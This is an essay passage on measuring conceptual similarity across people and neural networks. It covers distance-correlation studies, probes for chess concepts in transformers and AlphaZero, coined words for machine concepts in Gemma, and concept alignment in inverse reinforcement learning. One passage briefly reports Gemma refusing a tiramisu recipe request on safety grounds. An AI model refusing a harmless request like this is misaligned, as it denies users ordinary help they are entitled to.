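After training, they measured the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden layer and correlated one network's distances with another's. Each network has 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances, whether it has three hidden units or ten, and these don't depend on which unit is which. The networks can therefore be compared without deciding which units correspond.

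In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. In the second, the researchers varied the number from one to ten. They used only the real code, now with 61 readings per sample, and a variation on the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the colours, so the researchers left them out of the results.

| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
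|---|---|
| Same code, different random starting weights | above 0.87 for every pair |
| Real, binary and gaussian codes with one another | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks because these "species" had rather similar senses. Before any training, the distances between the real inputs were almost identical to those between the gaussian inputs, and the distances between the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The hidden layers did not simply copy their inputs, though. In the second experiment, their distances correlated with those of the inputs at only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one.

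The last row counts against the claim that networks which agree on the categories will also agree on the structure, since both kinds of network had learned the colours. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure mainly to shorter training. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes their fuller 2000 article, which compares the order of the distances between pairs of samples, from closest to most distant. He reports that every pair of networks with at least three hidden units scored high.

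This is essentially RSA, the method that *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) later introduced for comparing brains with models. Current claims that AI models are converging rely on closely related methods.

### Churchland's "decisive answer"

Laakso and Cottrell presented their measure as the kind of criterion of similar content that Fodor and Lepore had demanded. Churchland agreed, and in 1998 called the work "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". He also revised his theory. A point in the space now got its content from its causal relations to things in the environment and from its position relative to the other meaningful points, rather than its position along the axes.

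Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had solved a different problem. Each axis in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces is the activation of one hidden unit, whereas an axis in a space of meanings is a property such as hardness. The method can show that two creatures with different numbers of neurons are in similar brain states. But Churchland also needed an argument that creatures in similar brain states have thoughts with similar content, and Fodor and Lepore found none in his work.

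They also offered a counterexample, simplified here. Ann compares things by hardness, colour and weight. Ben uses those three axes and a fourth, for how alive a thing is. Ann and Ben agree about rocks on the three shared axes, but Ben thinks rocks are as alive as turtles. Ann's space fits inside Ben's, yet their concepts of a rock seem very different.

This is a good objection to comparing only the part of Ben's space that he shares with Ann, which is how Fodor and Lepore understood Churchland's proposal. But Laakso and Cottrell measure distances in the whole space. Suppose that, on the shared axes, a rock is 1 unit from a turtle and 1 unit from an anvil. If Ben places rocks and turtles at 3 on the fourth axis and anvils at 0, the rock is still 1 unit from the turtle but √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 units from the anvil. His distances no longer match Ann's, so comparing distances reveals their disagreement.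 The comparison would miss the disagreement only if the test items were poorly chosen, for example if rocks were the only lifeless things among them.

So similarity can be measured across spaces with different axes, contrary to the original objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats that objection as answered.

### What the points are about

Fodor and Lepore were right, however, that matching distances don't determine content, and Laakso and Cottrell's own sequential networks show why. The samples were listed by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows. A network that gets only list numbers can learn to answer "red" for the low numbers. If somebody replaced sample 50 with a green one, the network would still answer "red", because its input would be the same.

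In the first experiment, these networks' distances correlated somewhat less with the other networks' distances than those did with each other. Even a perfect correlation would not have meant that both kinds of network represented colour. The researchers could pair up the points only because they knew which sample had produced each one, and a sample has other properties besides its colour, such as its place in a list. The same problem arose with the counter and the area-meter for the dots, and with the networks that Dujmović and colleagues trained on planted pixels.

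The second part of Churchland's revised theory would distinguish the networks, because one network's states depend on light and the other's depend on list numbers. Fodor and Lepore had also anticipated this move, and asked why, if causal relations to red things can make a state represent red, causal relations to dogs can't make a state represent dogs. The state's position in the space would then play no part in determining what it represents.

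Shea largely accepts that division of labour. In his theory, clusters of nearby points pick out the states that have content, and what those states represent depends on which properties of the samples matter to the network's task. Networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters, so he thinks Fodor and Lepore are wrong to tie content to the number of units. If two networks give the same outputs for the same samples, he treats a high score as sufficient, but not necessary, for the same content. Even this seems too generous, since the counter and the area-meter would count as having the same content when tested on cards where all the dots are the same size.

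Colour may also have been a favourable test case. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks. Networks trained on colour consistently arranged their categories in a way that matched people's judgements of colour. Networks trained to recognize faces could differ in how they arranged the faces, and the arrangements may not have matched any intuitive sense of which faces look alike.

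Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend a role for structure that depends less on a single match, proposing that a system can exploit several structural correspondences at once and check them against one another. For example, a network that compared list numbers with light readings could detect that sample 50 was in the wrong place. Such cross-checking seems a better basis for content than distances alone, because it depends on how the system uses the matches, which an experimenter can test by intervening.

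### Four jobs for sameness of meaning

Fodor and Lepore also argued that similarity of meaning would be of little use even if somebody could measure it, because it couldn't do the jobs for which people want a theory of meaning:

- *Truth.* "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true.
- *Combination.* People understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same thing to both.
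- *Translation.* A finite set of rules has to cover infinitely many sentences, which works only if the meanings of words combine in a regular way.
- *Explaining action.* A person who wants a diamond may refuse an imitation, however similar it is. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very much like one without.

The first argument succeeds against any theory that relies only on similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a severe obstacle to a traditional theory of meaning, but notes that most supporters of similarity reject some of that theory's requirements. Supporters could also keep an ordinary account of what "dead" refers to and use similarity separately to compare two people's ideas of death.

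The arguments about combination and action require concepts to be the same only within one person's mind. For Ann to reason from wanting a diamond to visiting a particular shop, what she wants and what she thinks the shop sells must be the same thing. Ben doesn't have to mean exactly the same by "diamond" as Ann does, and he can still build sentences and plans with a slightly different concept.

Fodor and Lepore's example about combination also depends on a shift in what similarity means. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. In a space with fixed axes, distances can't behave quite so badly:

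$$d(\text{cat},\text{explosion})\le d(\text{cat},\text{leopard})+d(\text{leopard},\text{explosion})$$

If both distances on the right are small, the one on the left can't be very large. But the limit grows with every link, so meaning could still drift a long way over a chain of translations, even if each one is close to the last.

### Could two people have no concepts in common?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a revolution can mean such different things by the same words that their theories are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common language can express both without loss. An Aristotelian would say that a falling stone, a ripening apple and a patient recovering from an illness are all in "motion", while a Newtonian would say this only of the stone. A translator can't just use a broader word, because the Aristotelian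 concept of motion depends on notions of place and matter that are equally unfamiliar to a Newtonian.

In Churchland's terms, the two physicists have different axes. We can still compare them, since asking both about the apple immediately shows the difference. Kuhn also thought that such differences don't prevent understanding. In later work he limited incommensurability to small groups of connected terms, and stressed that a historian can learn an old vocabulary without being able to translate it.

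In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that someone's concepts might be wholly different from ours. His test for whether a conceptual scheme was different was whether we could translate its speakers' language. But if we couldn't translate any of it, he argued, we would have no reason to think it was a language. To work out what speakers mean, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own standards, and we can make sense of a particular disagreement only if we do.

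Davidson's example of a partial difference is a man who watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl (the two kinds of boat differ in the position of a mast). The man may have misjudged the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. An interpreter has to choose the explanation that makes better sense of everything else the man says. Davidson saw no sharp line between having different beliefs and having different concepts. He also thought that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same, so he didn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme.

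Davidson's argument is convincing about people we can talk to, but less convincing as a limit on what minds could exist, because it infers what there could be from what an interpreter could recognize. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that a community of people with the minds of nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to deny that there were any concepts beyond their grasp. The argument also allows for small differences. Psychologists had to agree with children about much else before they could establish that children count a broken fork as two.

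Quine concluded, more radically, that there is no further fact about which concept a speaker who says "gavagai" has, so the linguist's problem isn't a lack of evidence. In one of his arguments, he reinterprets a whole language at once. Each name now refers to everything in the universe except the thing it normally names, and the predicates change to match, so that "is furry" applies to the rest of the universe around each furry thing. Every true sentence remains true, even though the words no longer refer to the same things.

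This is a general version of the objection to matching distances, because it preserves all the relations but changes the things they relate. Fodor, like Churchland in 1998, would appeal to causes. Rabbits cause people to say "rabbit", and the rest of the universe does so much less directly. That reply rules out the wilder reinterpretations, but it does not easily rule out that "rabbit" means undetached rabbit parts. This may not matter much for communication. If two interpretations agreed in every possible case, including every question about how many there are, the difference between them could not make a conversation go wrong.

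### How much similarity a conversation needs

Suppose Ben asks Ann for the small blue cup on the low shelf, and they agree 95% of the time on whether each of the words "small", "blue", "cup" and "low" applies to a given thing. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four words 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, and on ten such words only about 60% of the time. Yet requests like this nearly always succeed. There are only a few things on the shelf, so Ann can pick the one that fits best, and she can ask if she isn't sure. Similar concepts are enough here because she and Ben are dealing with the same objects and can correct mistakes.

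Which parts of a concept matter also depends on the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Francisco Calvo Garzón, who argued in 2003 that two people's activation patterns for "grandmother" must differ greatly because they know different things about their grandmothers. But if Ben says his grandmother is ill, Ann understands him without knowing her name or age. They need to agree on what a grandmother is and what being ill involves. The objection is therefore serious for a measure that counts every association, but much less so for people talking.

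It also suggests an answer to the question about Nebraska. There may be no general rule for how much two concepts can differ and still count as similar, but there are rules for particular purposes. Two people planning a drive to Nebraska have to agree on where it is, but it doesn't matter if only one of them has heard of Guadalajara.

For some words, a similar meaning is not enough. "Not" has no useful near-synonym, and a person who takes "all" to mean "nearly all" will misunderstand a promise to repay all of a loan. "Seven" also needs an exact shared meaning, and "cup" sometimes does too. If Ben is ordering a crate for every cup in a warehouse and Ann draws the line between cups and bowls differently, they may disagree about how many crates he needs.

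## Human chess concepts inside chess-playing networks

The best chess programs have played better than any person for decades, so if a network divides chess positions into different kinds than a grandmaster does, the network's division may be the better one. By contrast, a vision model that miscounts the forks in an image is wrong, because the correct count depends on people's concept of a fork.

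Chess also makes such differences easier to study. Players have spent centuries naming their ideas, and the Elo rating, which rises with wins against strong opponents, measures how well a person or program plays.

### Six concepts in one network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level (about 2750 Elo) without searching through possible continuations.

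They chose six strategic concepts. One was centre control, which means occupying or attacking the squares in the middle of the board. Another was the knight outpost, an advanced square where a pawn protects the knight and enemy pawns can't easily chase it away. The other four were open files and diagonals, pawn play in the centre, advancing the pawns on the left (files a to c), and advancing the pawns on the right (files f to h).

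The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate such concepts. For unfamiliar positions, the researchers used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Memorized openings are useless in Chess960, but the strategic ideas still apply. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

The network receives a position and a move as a sequence of 79 tokens. The researchers recorded its activations after layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18 and trained three kinds of probe on them. Two were linear and used only the activations at the move's token. One of these, the concept vector, is a direction chosen so that positions with the concept score higher along it than positions without it. The other, logistic regression, classifies each position as having the concept or not. The third probe was a small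 neural network that used the activations at all 79 tokens.

In layers 2 and 5, the concept vector was about 80% to 85% accurate for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how accurate the two linear probes were on unfamiliar positions after training on standard chess.

| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
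|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns on files a to c | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Pawns on files f to h | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The concept vector's higher scores may not mean that it detects the concept better. It has no cut-off for deciding whether a position contains the concept, so it can only rank two positions against each other, which is easier than classifying one alone. If the values a probe gives to positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that ranks 85% of pairs correctly would classify only about 77% of single positions correctly.

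Lomasov and colleagues compared the layers of one network and concluded that "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens", and that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But a later layer is a later step in choosing a move, not a stronger player. Testing whether networks lose human concepts as they get stronger would require comparing weaker and stronger networks.

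### What a falling score can mean

The high early scores may arise because the move is part of the input, and "advancing the pawns on files a to c" describes a kind of move. If the move pushes the a-pawn, a probe at the move's token could detect that even if the network represented no strategy. By the late layers, the same token has to encode the network's estimate for the move, and the details of the move may no longer be encoded there. Similarly, a person who has decided to put her knight on an outpost doesn't need the idea of an outpost to move the piece.

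Lomasov and colleagues do not report results for the same probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Those results would show how much of the 85% comes from what the network learned.

Even if the early layers compute the concept, a linear probe can fail to detect it in a late layer that still represents it. Suppose the late layer represents an outpost with two values that have the same sign when there is an outpost, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when there isn't. No weighted sum of the two values separates these cases, though a layer after it could easily do so.

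The third probe could in principle have found such patterns, and it could have matched the logistic regression by ignoring every token except the move. Yet it scored lower on all six concepts, probably because it was trained on too few examples, so its low scores in late layers don't show that the information was gone.

Two further experiments would distinguish between the main explanations. The first would train a non-linear probe at layer 15 on many more labelled positions. The second would erase the concept's direction at layer 5 and check whether the network stops favouring outposts, with the erasure of a random direction of the same size as a control.

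| If the early layers compute the concept and the network then | Non-linear probe at layer 15 | Erasing the concept at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| uses it and drops it | near chance | changes the choice of move |
| keeps it in a non-linear form and uses it | well above chance | changes the choice of move |
| never uses it | near chance | makes no difference |

The intervention matters most, because only the result in the last row would mean that the network chooses its moves without the human concept. Even that result would not establish that the late layers contain "alien" concepts, which would require identifying what those layers do contain and showing that it sorts positions in a consistent way that people lack.

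The drop on Chess960 is also hard to interpret. The abstract gives it as 10% to 20%, but across all three probes it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. The researchers infer that the network relies on memorized patterns. However, the probes were also trained only on standard positions, so they may have learned to rely on something that correlates with outposts in standard chess but not in Chess960.

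Training the probe on Chess960 alone avoids that problem, but logistic regression then did even worse on every concept. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to parse. A simpler explanation is that the probe had to fit 1,024 weights to at most 240 positions. Accuracy fell least for centre control, the concept that depends least on where the pieces start, as expected if the network represents it in a fairly general way. The network's play, which falls close to amateur level in Chess960, is better evidence that it relies on familiar patterns.

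A 15-layer chess transformer shows a different pattern. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extracted the moves the network would choose at each layer and measured which concepts from a conventional engine those moves favoured. The preferences were erratic up to layer 5 and mostly stable from layer 6 to layer 10. This doesn't look like a steady drift away from human ideas, although the experiment measured preferences rather than what a probe can read.

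### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Earlier work on AlphaZero included the missing baselines. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network proposes moves and predicts the result, and a search procedure uses the proposed moves to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wrote 116 such functions and added the parts of the evaluation formula used by Stockfish 8, a conventional engine. They then trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions per concept, for every layer of AlphaZero's network and at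 many points over its million training steps.

For many concepts, the scores were low on the raw input and on the untrained network, and they stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose with depth until around layer 10 of 20 and stayed level through the later layers. So a strong chess network can keep human concepts in its later layers. The comparison with the transformer is loose, though, because AlphaZero's network evaluates a position without being given a move.

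There were exceptions. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read during training and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. After 100,000 steps, its score for material (the value of the pieces on the board) also became harder to read from the later layers. This is better evidence that getting stronger can move a network away from human concepts, because it compares the same network at different strengths.

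McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's network was furthest off. In all twelve where the prediction was far too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula apparently counted the queen as still in play, while AlphaZero's network had already allowed for its loss. The probe seems to have missed Stockfish's score there because the network's evaluation was more useful than Stockfish's formula.

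In a later preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of intervention that the transformer study lacks. They found that strengthening a concept's vector inside AlphaZero improved its play on puzzles about that concept. They could also still read Strategic Test Suite concepts from its late layers, scoring 0.90 to 0.92 on a different measure from the one Lomasov and colleagues used.

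### Extracting concepts that people lack

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already named. In the published version of that work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without human labels. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a vector in the network's activations can represent it. Their method has five steps:

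1. *Choose positions.* They take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points and keep the positions where the two prefer different moves. Whatever explains the difference was probably learned late in training.

2. *Contrast plans.* From each position, AlphaZero's search explores many sequences of moves. The researchers pair the sequence it prefers with clearly worse ones.

3. *Find a vector.* They look for a vector $v$ that scores the preferred sequence at least as high as the worse one after every move, while using as few units as possible:

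$$\min \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of each sequence, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the condition needs a margin to be useful. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

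4. *Teach it to another network.* They collect positions that fit the vector and train an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that rarely chose the right move in them, to copy the final version's moves. Then they test it on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

5. *Check that it is new.* They run grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extract a set of basic directions from each. They keep a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct it better than the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors.

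The novelty check shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. People may still know the concept, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first looked for the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then studied AlphaZero's chosen continuations for those puzzles, without any explanation or label, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

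| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes consistent with these counts give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

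Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for stranger moves in general. To test for this, a control group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before the final test. The researchers ran that control on the student networks, which learned less from random positions. But networks that studied a concept's positions also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was general skill.

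An opening position illustrates one concept the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, this justified giving up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

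Chess players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to which positions, because people learn early which ideas are supposed to be relevant in a position. If so, the grandmasters may have learned when to use concepts they already had. The researchers admit it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

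A sorting task could help to settle this. Researchers could mix new puzzles from several of AlphaZero's concepts and ask the grandmasters to group them. A player who had learned the concepts should sort the puzzles into the same groups as AlphaZero's vectors do, while one who had only become more adventurous would not.

### Overlapping vocabularies

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both AlphaZero studies, makes a more general argument for learning from machines. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) pictures two overlapping circles, *H* for the concepts people have and *M* for those a machine has. Some concepts lie in both circles and others in only one. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts and that they still discuss. Kim places this move in *M* but outside *H*.

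Kim uses the Korean word *jeong* as a comparison. It means an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. English speakers would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it fully. Kim thinks the gap between people and machines is probably wider, because machines don't have families or a wish to survive. Machines may have no counterpart to some human values, and they may do things that people have no words for. She concludes that people have to expand their vocabulary to align machines with human values and to anticipate unexpected behaviour.

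She uses saliency maps as an example of what goes wrong when researchers assume that the circles coincide. These maps are supposed to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, but in 2018 she and her colleagues found that the maps hardly changed when they randomized a trained network's weights. This is a good reason to distrust those maps, but weak evidence for concepts that only machines have, because a bad method would fail even if the two circles coincided.

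The circles also don't show that a concept can be partly shared. Kim's few sentences about *jeong* gave her audience some of the concept, enough to know that love at first sight isn't *jeong*. Similarly, AlphaZero's score for material seems to partly overlap with Stockfish's, agreeing in most positions but not when a queen is about to be captured.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for concepts that people and machines don't share. If researchers call an internal state "sentiment", they tend to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment, while a new word is a reminder that it may not. New words can also be combined with existing ones, so a person could ask for an answer that is good in the machine's sense, but short.

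In their method, the researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They write prompts containing it and pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training changes only the vector for the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses it. They tried this with Gemma, an open Google model:

- *A word for keeping to a length.* Prompts asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never complied on the test prompts, but it often did when the new word replaced "ensure".
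- *A word for variety.* Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.
- *A word for what Gemma rates as good.* The preferred answers were those to which Gemma itself gave high scores. Asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, it produced ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones.

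The first two words teach the model a human concept, and the third is meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. But a word may work without meaning what its makers intended. Both length ranges call for long answers, so the first word could mean little more than "write at length" to the model. Asking for fewer than 50 words would test this, much as the reversed cards separated number from area.

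Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They argue that machines with superhuman skill will have more concepts that people lack. AlphaZero offers some support for this, although most of the human concepts remained readable in it. Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that existing words are enough, because a long description is too clumsy to use repeatedly. Few people would want to describe a house each time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to give a concept a short name once people understand it, but they accept that the name doesn't supply the understanding.

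### Whose concepts should give way?

Rane and colleagues want AI systems to understand the world through human concepts, while Kim wants people to learn some of the machines' concepts. The aims are compatible, and two of the three words for Gemma serve the first, but each suits different situations. A system asked for seven cups has to be able to use the ordinary concept of a cup, even if it has a cleverer way to classify crockery. Someone who wants to play better chess, however, would miss what AlphaZero has to offer by sticking to ordinary concepts.

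Researchers can also train chess networks specifically to play like humans. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies one such network, Maia-3, which learned to imitate people's biases as well. Raising its skill level brings deeper layers into use, which the paper compares with the way stronger human players plan further ahead. Such a network should predict a club player's next move better than AlphaZero would, even though AlphaZero would beat it.

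Learning a machine's concepts is safest where people can check the results without relying on those concepts. A long series of games will show whether a queen sacrifice leads to a better position. Gemma's concept of a good answer has no such check, because Gemma both supplied the training scores and graded the results. Refusals were among the answers it often scored lowest, and a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good produced a refusal on safety grounds. Researchers could at least test whether people have learned what the word means by showing them pairs of new answers and asking which one Gemma would score higher.

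## Reading someone's preferences with the wrong concepts

People who study AlphaZero's moves have to guess the ideas behind them. An AI system that learns what people want by watching them has to guess their concepts in the same way, and if it guesses wrong, it can also misread what they want. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone standing in a bike lane while she waits to cross a road. She may not know what a bike lane is, but an observer who assumes she does could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

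*Value alignment* means getting an AI system to act in line with what people value. Rane and colleagues think people and machines have to align their concepts first.

### From a path to a preference

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Its advantage over copying the behaviour is that the inferred reward can also be used in new situations. For example, a system that works out from what someone eats at home that she dislikes spinach can predict what she will order in a restaurant.

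If $\zeta$ is the path a person took and $R$ is a possible reward, the observer calculates how probable each reward is, given the path:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)=\frac{P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

The observer also needs a *transition function* $T$ to work out how likely a path is under some reward. $T$ gives the probability of each outcome of each action. For instance, walking into a locked door leaves a person where she was. Standard IRL assumes that the person planned with the true $T$ and chose the best path, apart from some random mistakes.

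People don't plan like that. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person first forms a *construal*, a simplified picture of the task that includes only some of its causes and effects. The best construal $c$ is the one with the highest *value of representation*:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the plan the person makes with the construal, $U$ is how well that plan works in the real world, and $|c|$ is the number of details in the construal. Someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the room without thinking about the couch has a simple construal, but a poor one if she trips over the couch.

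Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes that were fully visible on a screen. In one experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. In another experiment, some obstacles were far from the best path but mattered for choosing it, and the theory still helped predict which ones people remembered.

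Rane and colleagues build construals into IRL. Their observer infers the reward together with $\tilde T$, the transition function the person planned with:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and dividing by $P(\zeta)$ as before makes the probabilities add up to 1. To work out how likely each possible preference is, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

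### What does Alice want?

In the main example, Alice is looking for coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery (the pink goal) than to a fast-food restaurant (the yellow goal). Some of the buildings in her way are unlocked, but she doesn't realize she could walk through them. In the mazes, the unlocked buildings are *notches*, light blue squares in dark blue blocks.

Alice walks through three mazes. In two, buildings surround the pink goal and the only way in is through a notch, so she goes to the yellow goal. In the third, the pink goal is out in the open, and she goes there.

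Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each plan produces the path it favours with probability 0.95 and the other path with probability 0.05.

| Alice's preference | Does she know about the notches? | Probability of yellow, yellow, pink |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Pink | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Yellow | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

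An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the notches considers only the top two rows. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers pink is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.045), or 5%. An observer who gives all four rows an equal chance puts it at about 90%.

The two observers saw the same paths. The one who allowed for ignorance did better mainly because of the third maze. From the two closed mazes alone, that observer would put the probability that Alice prefers pink at 33%, since her paths there fit a preference for yellow just as well.

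The answer also depends on how likely the observer initially thought Alice was to miss the notches. If that chance had been only 5%, the probability of pink would be exactly 50%.

The simulations showed the same pattern. When Alice preferred pink and didn't know about the notches, the reward-only model confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink. In the other three scenarios, where she knew about the notches or preferred yellow, the two models did about equally well.

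A reward-only observer could still predict Alice's walks through these closed mazes quite well. The mistake would matter if an assistant had to act for her, for example by fetching her coffee through an unlocked building that she hadn't noticed.

### What the bound shows

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that ignoring construals is risky. They compare the policies (rules for choosing actions) that the two observers would learn, and limit how far apart the policies can be in the reward they earn on the true task:

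$$|v_{\text{joint}}-v_{\text{reward only}}|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the mismatch between the real dynamics and the person's construal, measured at the situation $s$ and action $a$ where they differ most. $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The limit grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100.

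They infer that the risk grows just as quickly and that an observer may badly misjudge the reward. But this is an upper bound, so it only limits how large the gap can be, and it would hold even if the gap were always zero. It also concerns how well two policies perform, and two quite different rewards can lead to the same policy.

In Alice's case, the bound doesn't limit anything. She thinks a step into a notch would leave her where she is, but it would take her through, so the mismatch has its largest possible value, 2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180. But every policy's total reward is between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. With a mismatch of 2, the bound is uninformative whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5.

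The bound comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), in which Viano, Huang and colleagues studied a learner watching an expert whose environment has different dynamics from the learner's. They call the bound tight, and Rane and colleagues repeat this. But in the example meant to show this, the gap is only $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the mismatch, without the bound's square on $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is a tenth of what the bound allows. The example does show that the actual gap can grow in proportion to the mismatch, which is closer to what Rane and colleagues need.

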